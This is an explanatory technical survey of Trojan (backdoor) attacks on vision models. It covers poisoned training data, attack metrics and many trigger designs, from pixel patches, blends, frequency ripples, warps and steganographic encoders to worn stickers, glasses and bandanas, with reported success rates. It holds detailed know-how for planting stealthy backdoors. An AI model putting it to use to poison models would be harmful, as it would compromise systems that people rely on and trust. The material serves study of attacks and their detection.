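# Physical and digital triggers for Trojans in vision models

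## How a Trojan works in a vision model, and the two places a trigger can enter

A neural Trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the network works as its users expect. In a vision model, the trigger might be a sticker on a road sign, a pair of glasses, or a pattern of altered pixels too faint to see. Stickers and glasses are physical triggers, which are part of the scene the camera captures. Altered pixels are a digital trigger, which someone adds to the image after the camera has captured it.

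Three American university groups described the idea in its present form in 2017, each under a different name. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described how a company that pays an outside firm to train a network, or downloads one, could receive a "backdoored" network. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) borrowed its term from hardware Trojans, malicious changes to a chip that make it malfunction only under rare conditions. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used "backdoor poisoning" for an attack in which the attacker only adds some images to the training data. Later accounts disagree on which came first. The US standards institute NIST (2025) credits *BadNets*, while *A Survey on Neural Trojans* (Liu, Mondal and colleagues) credits *Neural Trojans*, with which it shares two authors. Geigel (2013)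 had already used "neural network Trojan" for conventional malware encoded in a network's weights, which modified code would run when a specific input arrived. The networks described in 2017 contain no such malware and do harm by giving wrong answers.

### Training a classifier, and adding a second rule

An image classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in an image as a grid of numbers and returns a probability for each possible label, and the label with the highest probability is its prediction. To train it, engineers collect labeled images and choose a loss function, which measures how far the classifier's output is from an image's listed label. They usually choose cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the listed label. The loss on an image is about 0.1 if that probability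 was 90% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The training program changes the parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the total loss, until the loss stops falling. Through this process, the parameters come to encode whatever regularities in the images predict the labels, without anyone specifying what a stop sign looks like.

An attacker can therefore add a regularity to the training data. In the basic method of Gu and colleagues, the attacker adds a small mark to some of the training images and changes their labels to a target label of the attacker's choice. These altered images are called poisoned samples. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish them from the other images, so it fits the model's parameters to both.

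Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, who built Trojans into face recognition models, write the quantity that training then minimises as a joint loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i)}_{\text{clean loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta, x'_j, y_t)}_{\text{attack loss}}$$

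Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\ell$ for the loss on a single image. The first sum runs over the $n$ clean images $x_i$ with their correct labels $y_i$. It rises when the model gets a clean image wrong, so minimizing it keeps the model accurate on clean images and the Trojan hidden. The second sum runs over the $m$ poisoned images $x'_j$, all of which carry the target label $y_t$. It rises when the model gives a poisoned image any other label, including the true one.

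Suppose the trigger is a sticker and the target label is Bob. Images of Alice without the sticker are labeled Alice in the first sum, and images of her with it are labeled Bob in the second. If the same holds for everyone else in the dataset, only the sticker reliably separates the two groups, so the parameters with the lowest total loss are those that respond to it. The two sums need not conflict, since they cover different images. Wenger and colleagues found that the training settings that gave a low loss on clean images also embedded the Trojan. The Trojaned model's clean loss fell along much the same curve as that of a model without a Trojan, so an engineer watching only that curve would not have noticed anything wrong.

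An attacker who only contributes data doesn't have to implement this formula, because when the victim runs ordinary training on a mixed dataset, the total already consists of the two sums.

Gu and colleagues compare a Trojaned model to two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that only checks for the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second override the first. The attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user has specified the architecture. Poisoned training instead finds parameters that make the one network do both jobs.

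The examples also determine which images the second rule applies to. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, trained 19,264 models, about half of them with Trojans, to test detection methods. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes global triggers, which cause the model to give the target label to an image of any class, from class-conditional ones, which work on only one source class. To make a trigger class-conditional, the programme's test team also put the mark on images of other classes and left their labels correct, which trained the model to give the target label only when the mark appeared on an image of the source class.

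### Measuring a Trojan

Three numbers describe most experiments. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that are poisoned, $m/(n+m)$ in the notation above. For the other two, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give the standard definitions:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f_\theta(x) = y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_t]$$

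Clean accuracy is the probability that the model $f_\theta$ gives an ordinary test image $x$ its correct label $y$. Attack success rate is the probability that the model gives the target label to $T(x)$, the test image with the trigger added. An attacker wants both to be high, and usually wants the poisoning rate to be low because fewer poisoned images are harder to detect.

Attacks with very different poisoning rates can require fairly similar numbers of poisoned images. Chen and colleagues needed around 50 poisoned images in a training set of about 600,000, a rate below 0.01%, to pass 90% attack success. Wenger and colleagues needed a rate of 15–25% for their physical triggers, but they adapted an existing model with only a few hundred clean photographs, so that rate amounts to roughly 75 to 140 poisoned images.

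Attack success rates can also be misleading. Wenger and colleagues list a rate of about 10% for models with no Trojan. Their dataset contained ten people, so about one test photograph in ten already showed the target person, and a correct answer counted as a success. The operation $T$ also differs between digital and physical triggers. A researcher can add a digital trigger to thousands of test images in software, but for a physical trigger such as a scarf, somebody has to put it on and be photographed. A success rate for a physical trigger therefore covers only the people, places and lighting that the researchers photographed.

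Experiments also differ in whether the attacker changes the labels. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker gives the altered images false labels, for example by labeling a photograph of Alice with the sticker as Bob. Anyone who compares the image with its label may notice the mismatch. In clean-label poisoning, every image keeps a correct label, and the attacker alters the image so that the model still learns to associate the trigger with the target. NIST judges that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples but assume a more realistic attacker, one who can contribute images but cannot control how others label them.

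### How a Trojan differs from an adversarial example

An honestly trained vision model can also fail on an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make the model get it wrong. *Neural Trojans*, by Liu and colleagues, describes a well-known case in which researchers changed a picture of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a network labelled it a gibbon with very high confidence. Gu and colleagues call such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models", whereas a Trojan is put into the model by an attacker.

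To make an adversarial example, an attacker has to search for an alteration that happens to fool the model, so its appearance depends on the model's quirks. With a Trojan, the attacker picks the pattern first and training makes the model respond to it, so the trigger can be an ordinary object from a shop. But the attacker must get access to the model or its data before deployment, which an adversarial example does not require.

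A small patch that reliably flips a model's answer may be a planted trigger or a weakness that someone has discovered, and the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. Reese and colleagues report that this confusion affected TrojAI throughout, even though the test team tried to make its models robust against adversarial examples. The programme also found what it calls natural Trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from its data without any attacker, such as associating cows with grass, and that someone could later exploit. Abbasi and colleagues describe a hybrid attack, AdvTrojan, that works only when a poisoned model is given an image with a specially computed alteration.

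### From the scene to the model

*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) points out that vision research has often overlooked the processing inside the camera. That processing matters a good deal for triggers.

When a woman with a coloured sticker on her cheek stands in front of a door camera, light reflects off her face and the sticker and passes through the lens to the sensor. In most colour cameras, each point of the sensor sits behind a filter and measures only one colour. The raw measurements go to the image signal processor, which *All You Need is RAW* (2021) describes as a sequence of modules that turn sensor data into an image for human viewing or further analysis. Typical modules fill in the missing colours, reduce noise and adjust colour and brightness. The camera usually compresses the result into a file or video stream. Software then finds the face, crops the picture around it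 and resizes the crop to the network's input size, which was 224 by 224 pixels in the models of Wenger and colleagues. The classifier receives only this grid of numbers. The route from the light in the scene to the grid is called the imaging chain.

A physical trigger, such as a sticker on a face, enters before the camera captures the image. The sticker is then captured and processed along with the face, and its final appearance depends on light, distance and angle, which the attacker only partly controls. A digital trigger enters after capture, when an attacker edits the saved file, replaces the video stream, or changes the software that prepares images for the model. If this edit is the last step before the model, the pixels arrive exactly as the attacker designed them. Compression or resizing can alter an earlier edit, so the trigger has to work despite those changes.

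The entry point also limits what a trigger can be. Some digital triggers spread a faint noise pattern over the entire image. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) calls such triggers practically impossible to realise in a physical setting. TrojAI used triggers that recoloured the whole picture, for instance with a sepia tone. An attacker can do this to a file with one filter, but would have to tint the lens or change the lighting of the whole scene to get the same effect with a door camera.

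Specialists in identity checks make the same distinction for attacks that need no Trojan. NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity defines a presentation attack as one that shows something to the capture device in order to interfere with the system, and an injection attack as one that feeds untrusted biometric data or media into a program.

### Access during training and access at the moment of attack

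An attacker needs access twice, once to plant the Trojan and once to trigger it. NIST observes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. With a physical trigger, though, an attacker can control the testing data just by carrying the right object past a camera.

Chen and colleagues describe the weakest attacker in the early work, one who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can only add images. A single compromised member of a data collection team could carry out this attack. Outsiders can also tamper with training data, because developers assemble many training sets from the open web. Reese and colleagues describe how large datasets can be spread over many internet domains, some of which expire. An attacker can buy a lapsed domain and serve altered content to every developer who still downloads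 from it. The strongest attacker is the one who trains the model. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, the customer checks a delivered model by measuring its accuracy on held-out images, and a Trojaned model passes because those images do not contain the trigger.

Whether an attacker can use a digital trigger depends largely on who supplies the image. Wenger and colleagues object that digital triggers require access to the image processing software while it runs, a "rather strong assumption". *CIS-BA* (2025), on attacks against object detectors, likewise argues that the need for image editing weakens digital triggers in real-world applications. Both works study physical triggers instead. Their objection fits some systems better than others. It fits a car or a door camera well, because images pass from sensor to model inside a device that the attacker does not own. To add a digital trigger,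 the attacker would have to break into the device, and with that much control could probably change the decision directly, without a Trojan.

If a website accepts uploaded photographs, an attacker can edit the file before sending it. Remote identity checks fall somewhere between an upload form and a door camera. The trade publication Biometric Update reports in *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* that fraudsters now use virtual cameras and manipulated software calls to replace the media feed during such checks. They aim to pass off false media as genuine, not to set off a Trojan, but the same access would let an attacker insert a digital trigger. Physical triggers can be used in more of these settings, since an object can appear in an uploaded photograph as well as in front of a door camera.

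There is little evidence so far that anyone has used this access outside a laboratory. Reese and colleagues write that most publicly disclosed cases of poisoned or manipulated models are academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. They also ran TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. They warn that this does not guarantee safety. Detection methods miss some Trojans, and a Trojan that nobody has triggered shows few signs.

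An attacker does not have to plant and activate a Trojan through the same entry point. Wenger and colleagues mostly trained on real photographs of people wearing the trigger objects, but they also tried digitally pasting pictures of the objects into the training photographs. People who wore the real objects could still activate the resulting Trojans. An attacker can therefore plant a Trojan using only edited files and later activate it in front of a camera whose software is intact, where a search for tampered pixels would find none. *BadCLIP++* (2026) describes a similar test of digital planting and physical activation, on models trained on images together with text. The experimenters took patches they had used as digital triggers in training, some resembling QR codes, and printed them as stickers with ordinary office equipment. They put the stickers on more than ten kinds of object, including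 fruit, crockery and food packaging, and photographed the objects with two models of phone. They then gave the unedited photographs to the digitally trained models without further training. The stickers had uneven colours, slightly jagged edges and dimensions a little different from those of the original patches.

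## Triggers written into the image file

Each pixel in an ordinary colour image file has three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. An attacker who can edit the file can set any of these numbers to any value in that range, so a digital trigger can be one bright pixel or a slight change to every pixel. The earliest triggers were small, visible marks. Most later designs spread a fainter change over the whole image, which people are less likely to notice but can be harder for a model to learn.

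### A single pixel or a patch

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. They checked that this corner was dark in all the unaltered images, so that no ordinary digit would set off the Trojan. Then they trained a standard small network on the poisoned collection.

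They ran the one-pixel attack 90 times, once for every way of turning one digit into another. The least successful run, which turned 1 into 5, failed on 0.09% of the images with the trigger. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a normally trained network, which misclassified 0.5%. They also trained a network to add one to any digit that carried the trigger, and it made the intended mistake more than 99% of the time. The network still has to recognise the digit in this attack, because the label it outputs depends on the correct one.

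The first layer of a convolutional network consists of filters, small grids of weights slid across the image. Each filter responds to one local arrangement of light and dark. Gu and colleagues inspected these filters in networks trained to add one to a digit's label when the trigger was present, and found some that seemed to recognise only the trigger. In a later experiment with traffic signs, where the trigger appeared at many sizes and angles, they found no such filters in the first layer. Instead, groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present.

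MNIST is a very easy case for an attacker. The background is black and the bright pixel always appears in the same spot, which matters because a Trojan trained on a fixed patch can fail if the patch moves. The experiment also used a large share of poisoned images by later standards. Gu and colleagues report that the attack worked even when poisoned images made up "only 10%" of the training set.

### Blended patterns

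Chen and colleagues wanted a trigger that someone looking through the training images would miss. They mixed a pattern, which they called the key, into the whole image:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

Here $x$ is the original value of a pixel, $k$ is the value of the key at the same position, and $\alpha$ is the blend ratio. If the image pixel is 100 and the key pixel is 250, a ratio of 0.2 gives 0.2 × 250 + 0.8 × 100 = 130, which is a visible difference. A ratio of 0.02 gives 0.02 × 250 + 0.98 × 100 = 103. At a ratio of 1, the key replaces the image.

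The formula changes each pixel by $\alpha(k-x)$, so the same key is more visible in some places than in others. With the key pixel at 250 and the ratio at 0.2, a dark pixel of 20 rises to 66, while a bright pixel of 240 rises only to 242. A bright pattern is therefore easiest to see against a dark background.

The attacker can use a lower ratio in training than during the attack. The low ratio hides the pattern from people who check the data, and the higher one makes the model more likely to respond. Chen and colleagues tested this with two patterns, a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise, on a face recognition model with about 600,000 training images of 1,283 people. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the target label a probability above 85%.

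| Key | Training ratio | Poisoned images | Success at test ratio 0.1 | At 0.2 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 37% | 83% | not listed |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 577 | 93% | 99.9% | not listed |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 115 | 3% | 38% | 69% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 115 | 2% | 54% | 97% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 1,154 | 14% | 93% | 100% |

The models returned the target label more often at higher ratios. With 115 poisoned images, the Hello Kitty model gave the target label to 83% of test images at a ratio of 0.2 but 37% at 0.1. The noise-pattern model, trained at a ratio of 0.2, reached 97% at a test ratio of 0.5 and less than 2% at 0.1. Adding poisoned images raised the success rate at every ratio. When the researchers fed in the key alone, without a face, the models always returned the target label.

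The cartoon worked at a tenth of the training strength that the noise needed, but it isn't necessarily stealthier, because at 0.2 the cartoon is plainly visible, like a watermark, while the noise is still hard to see. Chen and colleagues judged this by eye. Very faint poisoning also reduced accuracy on clean images, which fell from 97.8% to 95.6% with 1,154 Hello Kitty images at 0.02, the largest loss in the experiment. This is probably because an image with so little of the key in it is, for training purposes, almost a clean image with a wrong label.

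A whole photograph can also serve as the trigger. In one experiment, training on five poisoned copies of a photograph, each with slight random noise, made the model give the target label to every new noisy copy in all ten repetitions. This method needs far fewer poisoned images than a pattern trigger, but it works only for that photograph and close variants of it.

A further test retrained only the last layer of VGG-Face, a published face recognition model. The Hello Kitty key now needed 1,154 poisoned images to reach 93%, whereas the noise key reached 99.9% with 11. Because the earlier layers didn't change, a key could work only through features the model already had. The noise evidently activated those features more strongly than the cartoon did.

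### Triggers computed from the model's own neurons

An attacker can also look for such a pattern deliberately. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who has downloaded a trained model but has none of its training data. The attacker first chooses an outline for the trigger, such as a square or a company logo, and then a neuron in one of the model's middle layers, preferably one with strong connections to the layer before it. A program adjusts the colours inside the outline to make that neuron's output as high as possible, in one example raising it from 0 to 107. The model already reacts strongly to the resulting patch of odd colours, so retraining only has to connect that reaction to the target label.

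Retraining also needs ordinary examples, or the model would stop recognizing the people it was originally trained on. The researchers generated substitutes by starting from an average face and adjusting it until the model classified it as a given person with high confidence. These images look little like the real people. Each one went into the retraining set twice, once with its own label and once with the trigger and the target label.

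They had first tried arbitrary triggers, with poor results. A logo, for example, affected many neurons slightly but none strongly, so changing the model to respond to it also damaged its normal behaviour. A trigger built around a randomly chosen neuron worked on 47% of images of people the model was trained to recognise, compared with 92% for a trigger built around a well-connected neuron.

Liu, Ma and colleagues then varied the trigger on VGG-Face, which Chen and colleagues had also used. The table gives the attack success rate for faces from the model's original training data and for faces from an outside collection.

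| What varied | Setting | Success, original faces | Success, outside faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Square | 86.8% | 100% |
| Shape | Company logo | 95.5% | 100% |
| Shape | Watermark spread over the image | 59.1% | 100% |
| Size | 4% of the image | 71.5% | 100% |
| Size | 7% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Size | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Transparency | 70% | 36.2% | 91.0% |
| Transparency | 50% | 59.2% | 98.7% |
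| Transparency | 30% | 86.8% | 100% |
| Transparency | None | 98.8% | 100% |

Almost every trigger worked on the outside faces, probably because the model was never trained to recognise those people and so had no confident prediction for the trigger to override. The original faces are a harder test, and on them the spread-out watermark did much worse than the compact square. The researchers attribute this to pooling, a step in which the network keeps only the largest value from each small region. A compact trigger produces a cluster of large values, whereas a thin pattern produces scattered ones, and pooling often keeps values from the face instead.

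Chen and colleagues' noise also covered the whole image and worked almost perfectly on the same model, although at a blend ratio of 0.5 and with a new set of people to recognise. The watermark's weakness therefore doesn't apply to all patterns that cover the whole image, and it may come partly from retraining a finished model on substitute faces.

The 4% trigger also lowered accuracy on the original clean faces by 22.8 percentage points, while the 10% trigger did not lower it. An attacker who shrinks the patch to avoid notice may therefore produce a model that its users would reject for poor accuracy.

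### Triggers defined by frequency

Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies describe broad areas that change gradually, such as a sky, and high frequencies describe edges and fine texture. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses, calculates how much of each frequency an image contains. In natural photographs, most of the content lies in the low frequencies.

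Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, applied this transform to images with the triggers then in use, including patches, blends and watermarks. All of the triggers added an unusual amount of high-frequency content, even those that were hard to see. Patches add it because they have sharp edges, and blends because combining two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels differ more than they normally would. These traces were regular enough for a simple classifier to catch 98.5% of the altered images. Blurring an existing trigger to remove the traces weakened the attack too much, so Zeng and colleagues used optimisation to design smooth triggers instead.

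Later that year, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, built a trigger out of frequencies. They separated the image's brightness from its colour, because people are less sensitive to small errors in colour. They divided the colour information into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, strengthened one middle and one high frequency in each block, and converted the result back to an ordinary image. In the usual form of the frequency transform, adding 50 to one frequency in a block of that size changes no value by more than about 3, so the trigger is a faint ripple over the whole picture. The attack succeeded 98.78% of the time on average and lowered clean accuracy by 0.56 percentage points.

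The pair of frequencies was a compromise between being hard to see and surviving smoothing. Wang and colleagues note that a higher frequency is harder to see, but that smoothing the image can erase it. A lower frequency survives smoothing but can leave visible blotches if it is strong. Their ripple is the same for every image, so it amounts to a very faint fixed pattern in the pixels. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) describes another method, FIBA, that mixes the low frequencies of two pictures, and observes that both methods' triggers remain visible in the frequency spectrum.

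### Warping

All the triggers so far add something to the picture, whereas *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) moves the existing content. It places a coarse grid of points over the image, gives each point a small random shift, and interpolates smoothly between the points to get a shift for every pixel. It then redraws the image, taking each pixel's value from its shifted position. The attacker generates this warp once and applies it to every image, but the resulting changes in pixel values depend on the picture. A plain wall hardly changes, while the edge of a road sign bends slightly.

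They avoided simple stretches, rotations and changes of perspective because moving a camera produces the same effects. If the trigger had been one of these, a clean photograph taken from a different angle could have matched it by accident.

In the first versions, the Trojan worked, but the network had learned small pixel-level side effects of the redrawing instead of the warp. A detection method that reconstructs triggers showed this by recovering a few scattered dots. Nguyen and Tran therefore changed the training data. About 10% of the images had the chosen warp and the target label, and another 20% had the same warp with random disturbance added and kept their correct labels. Both groups contained the side effects, so these no longer predicted the target label, and the network had to learn the particular warp.

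The attack succeeded between 98.8% and 99.9% of the time on four image collections. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of objects and animals, the network gave 99.55% of the warped images the target label and still classified 93.55% of the randomly disturbed ones correctly. The researchers explained the warping to 40 people and asked them to separate warped images of road signs from genuine ones. They got 28% of their answers wrong, compared with at most 7.7% for earlier kinds of trigger. When the researchers displayed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, 96% still produced the target label.

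### Hidden messages

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. In an early use of it for Trojans, *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) hid text in each poisoned image. Networks struggled to learn short texts, but longer ones were less well hidden.

In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) jointly trained an encoder network to write a short string into an image and a decoder network to read it back. Training penalises the encoder for visible changes and both networks when the decoder misreads the string. The encoder learns to add faint noise that varies with the image, even when the string is the same. To plant the Trojan, the attacker runs some of the target model's training images through the encoder and gives them the target label, but has no other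 part in that model's training. To set off the Trojan, the attacker runs a new image through the same encoder.

With 10% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of test images from a 200-class subset of ImageNet and on 100% of faces in a 100-person dataset. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. Poisoning 2% of the training images still gave a success rate above 95%.

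Li and colleagues also tested whether noise made for one image works on another. On ImageNet the success rate fell to 23.3%, but on faces it stayed at 98.1%. They suggest that faces are similar enough for noise made for one to work on another. They also ran images of random static through the encoder, and the Trojaned models gave the target label almost every time. The models had apparently learned some common property of the encoder's output that did not depend on the image containing a recognisable picture.

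Their measurements of image quality show how loosely numbers and visibility are related. A common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the altered image is closer to the original:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMSE}}$$

RMSE is the root-mean-square difference between the pixel values of the two images. On ImageNet, the encoder's images scored 27.2 decibels, which corresponds to an RMSE of about 11 on the 255-step pixel scale. That is only slightly better than the 25.6 decibels for a solid white square in the corner. The same square blended in at 10% scored 45.8, yet Li and colleagues found it quite obvious, especially on dark backgrounds, while the encoder's images looked natural to them. A small change in one place can be more noticeable than a larger one spread over the whole image.

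*Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) has since applied the same kind of encoder to models from phone apps.

### A hidden pattern inside the network

*LoneNeuron* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines the trigger inside the model rather than in the image. Its attacker, unlike the one Gu and colleagues described, can change the network's architecture. The attacker publishes or alters a model together with its code, and adds a single neuron that fires only when certain values near the start of the network form a secret sequence of bits. An ordinary image has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching a 32-bit sequence.

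Many different small changes to an image can produce the same sequence inside the network. The attacker can give one picture any number of different watermarks, each changing pixel values by at most 2 to 5 steps, depending on the dataset. These watermarks have no pixel pattern in common. In image classification, the attack succeeded every time. It did not change clean accuracy because the added neuron does not activate on clean images.

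The drawback for the attacker is that a careful reader could find the Trojan in the code. In a survey by Liu, Li and colleagues, 44.6% of machine learning researchers and 21.8% of practitioners said they would read the source code of a third-party model.

### Watermarks as triggers in image-editing models

More recent work uses existing encoders from the watermarking industry and research to attack models that produce pictures. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, used InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a photograph according to a written instruction such as "change the church to a mosque". They trained it to ignore the instruction and return one fixed picture whenever the photograph contained an invisible watermark. They present this partly as a protection, since owners could watermark their photographs to stop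 others from editing them.

Every watermark carried the same 100-bit message, and 10% of the training examples were watermarked. The researchers compared three existing encoders. The Trojaned model returned the fixed picture for 95.6% of watermarked photographs with StegaStamp, 89.4% with RoSteALS, and 55.2% with VINE. VINE also caused the most false activations, with the model returning the fixed picture for 11.4% of photographs without a watermark, compared with 0.3% for RoSteALS and none for StegaStamp.

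VINE disturbs the image least, with a PSNR of 37.9 decibels, compared with 31.9 for StegaStamp and 28.4 for RoSteALS. These figures correspond to typical differences of about 3, 6 and 10 steps out of 255. RoSteALS changed the pixels most but did not work best, so the size of the pixel change does not explain the results. Chen, Huang and colleagues attribute them to changes in the compressed internal version of the image on which the editing model operates, which StegaStamp altered the most. With only three encoders, this explanation is plausible but not established. It fits the earlier finding that a trigger works well when it strongly affects features the model already has.

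They then distorted the watermarked photographs, at strengths taken from a standard watermarking benchmark, before giving them to the model. They left out VINE because of its poor results.

| Distortion | Success with StegaStamp | Success with RoSteALS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 89.4% |
| Erasing part of the image | 92.6% | 90.6% |
| JPEG compression | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| Added noise | 81.6% | 61.8% |
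| Brightness change | 77.7% | 75.5% |
| Contrast change | 68.1% | 75.6% |
| Blur | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| Cropping and resizing | 19.7% | 3.2% |
| Rotation | 1.9% | 0.6% |

Both Trojans mostly still worked when the image was compressed or part of the picture was missing, but rotation almost entirely disabled them. The rotated image may still contain the message. A watermark's decoder can include a component that realigns the image before reading it, but the editing model has to work with the image as given. After JPEG compression, 8.3% of photographs without a watermark also set off the StegaStamp Trojan, which had no false activations on undistorted images.

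## Triggers worn or placed in front of the camera

An object becomes a trigger the same way a pattern of pixels does, when the model trains on pictures that contain it and carry the target label. The work of making the poisoned samples differs. An attacker can photograph people wearing the object, which takes time and willing subjects but captures how it looks in real light and from several sides. The attacker can instead cut the object out of one picture and paste it into existing photographs. A program can do that thousands of times, but every copy shows the object from the same side and in the same light.

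### Pasted stickers and glasses

Gu and colleagues used 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They pasted a sticker about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the stop signs in these pictures and changed the labels of those signs to "speed limit". The sticker was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. Each picture came with a box marking the sign's position and size but not its angle, so the sticker didn't tilt when the sign did.

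The three Trojaned models misclassified stop signs as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time with the yellow square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. These test stickers were also pasted into the images. The models' average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, against 90.0% for an honestly trained model. The bomb model's accuracy fell further on clean speed-limit signs, where it was only 76.3%, against 88.3% for the honestly trained model. A customer who checked each class separately might therefore have become suspicious.

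A related Trojan, which made the model give any wrong label to a sign with a sticker, partly survived retraining on another country's signs. Gu and colleagues took the American model and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The resulting model correctly labeled 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the sticker. A Swedish model built from an American one without the Trojan was only 2.5 points less accurate on signs with the sticker than on clean signs. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of the trigger-detecting neurons by 20 before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the sticker and 68.3% on clean signs.

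Chen and colleagues took a picture of purple sunglasses and one of black-framed reading glasses from the internet and laid them over the eyes of people in existing photographs, a method they call accessory injection. A second version, blended accessory injection, applies their blending formula only where the glasses cover the face. The training images use a blend ratio of 0.2, which leaves a faint shadow that people easily overlook. The attack images use a ratio of 1, which makes the glasses solid, much as if the person were wearing them.

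With solid glasses of medium size, 57 poisoned samples were enough for a success rate of around 90%. With faint glasses, the success rate depended heavily on the pair. With 57 samples, the purple sunglasses still passed 90%, but the large black-framed pair reached only 7.25%. The medium black-framed pair reached only 22.13% with 115 samples. All the pairs passed 90% with 577 samples. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses do better because they cover more of the area around the eyes, so a faint version changes more of the picture.

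These tests used the same picture of the glasses as the training images, in roughly the same place on the face. A real pair, by contrast, can slide down the nose, reflect a window and look different from the side.

### Real objects on real people

In their only test with a real object, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a model trained on images with squares pasted in can respond to a real piece of paper, but one photograph isn't enough to estimate how often it would.

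Chen and colleagues went further, though still on a small scale. They photographed five friends from five angles, in black sunglasses and in red-framed reading glasses, for a total of 50 photographs. To test each person on a model trained without that person's face, they used the 20 photographs of the other four wearing the same pair, together with up to 180 existing face pictures into which they had faintly pasted the glasses. They found that the attack needed both kinds of poisoned sample, the real photographs and the edited pictures.

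The results varied a lot from person to person. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned training samples were enough for two of the five people to get the target label in every photograph, but the other three never reached 100%, even with 200 samples. The reading glasses worked less well, although with 80 samples every person got the target label in at least one of five photographs. Some photographs from extreme angles worked even though little more than the side of the glasses was visible. Each success rate is based on five photographs, so a single photograph changes it by 20 percentage points. As in the other tests, the model had to pass the 85% threshold, which is stricter than most studies use.

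They repeated the test on VGG-Face, again retraining only its last layer, and the attack became easier for some people. One volunteer in reading glasses succeeded every time after the model had trained on 20 poisoned samples. On the first model, the same person's success rate was still below 100% with 200 samples.

Wenger and colleagues built a much larger collection, with 3,205 photographs taken on a phone indoors and outdoors. Ten volunteers wore seven objects, one at a time: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos (one an outline, one filled in), a strip of white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. Of the photographs, 2,670 show a person with an object and 535 without. The researchers adapted three existing face recognition networks to the ten volunteers, using each volunteer in turn as the target. In the table, poisoned photographs make up 25% of the training set, and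 the clean accuracy is in brackets after the attack success rate.

| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
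| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |

Wenger and colleagues conclude that every object except the earrings works as a trigger, provided the attacker poisons 15–25% of the training data. The results support this for VGG16, but on the other two networks, several of the small objects lowered clean accuracy by eight to ten points from the 99–100% of models without a Trojan, a drop that a careful buyer might notice. The sunglasses and the bandana, the two largest objects, were the most reliable, and they kept working when the researchers blurred or compressed the test photographs or added noise to them.

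In a further test, the researchers used a different phone to film volunteers wearing the bandana in a setting absent from the training photographs. They ran software to find the faces in the video, and the model gave the target label to 95% of them. So the Trojan did not depend on the backgrounds of the original photographs, at least for the bandana.

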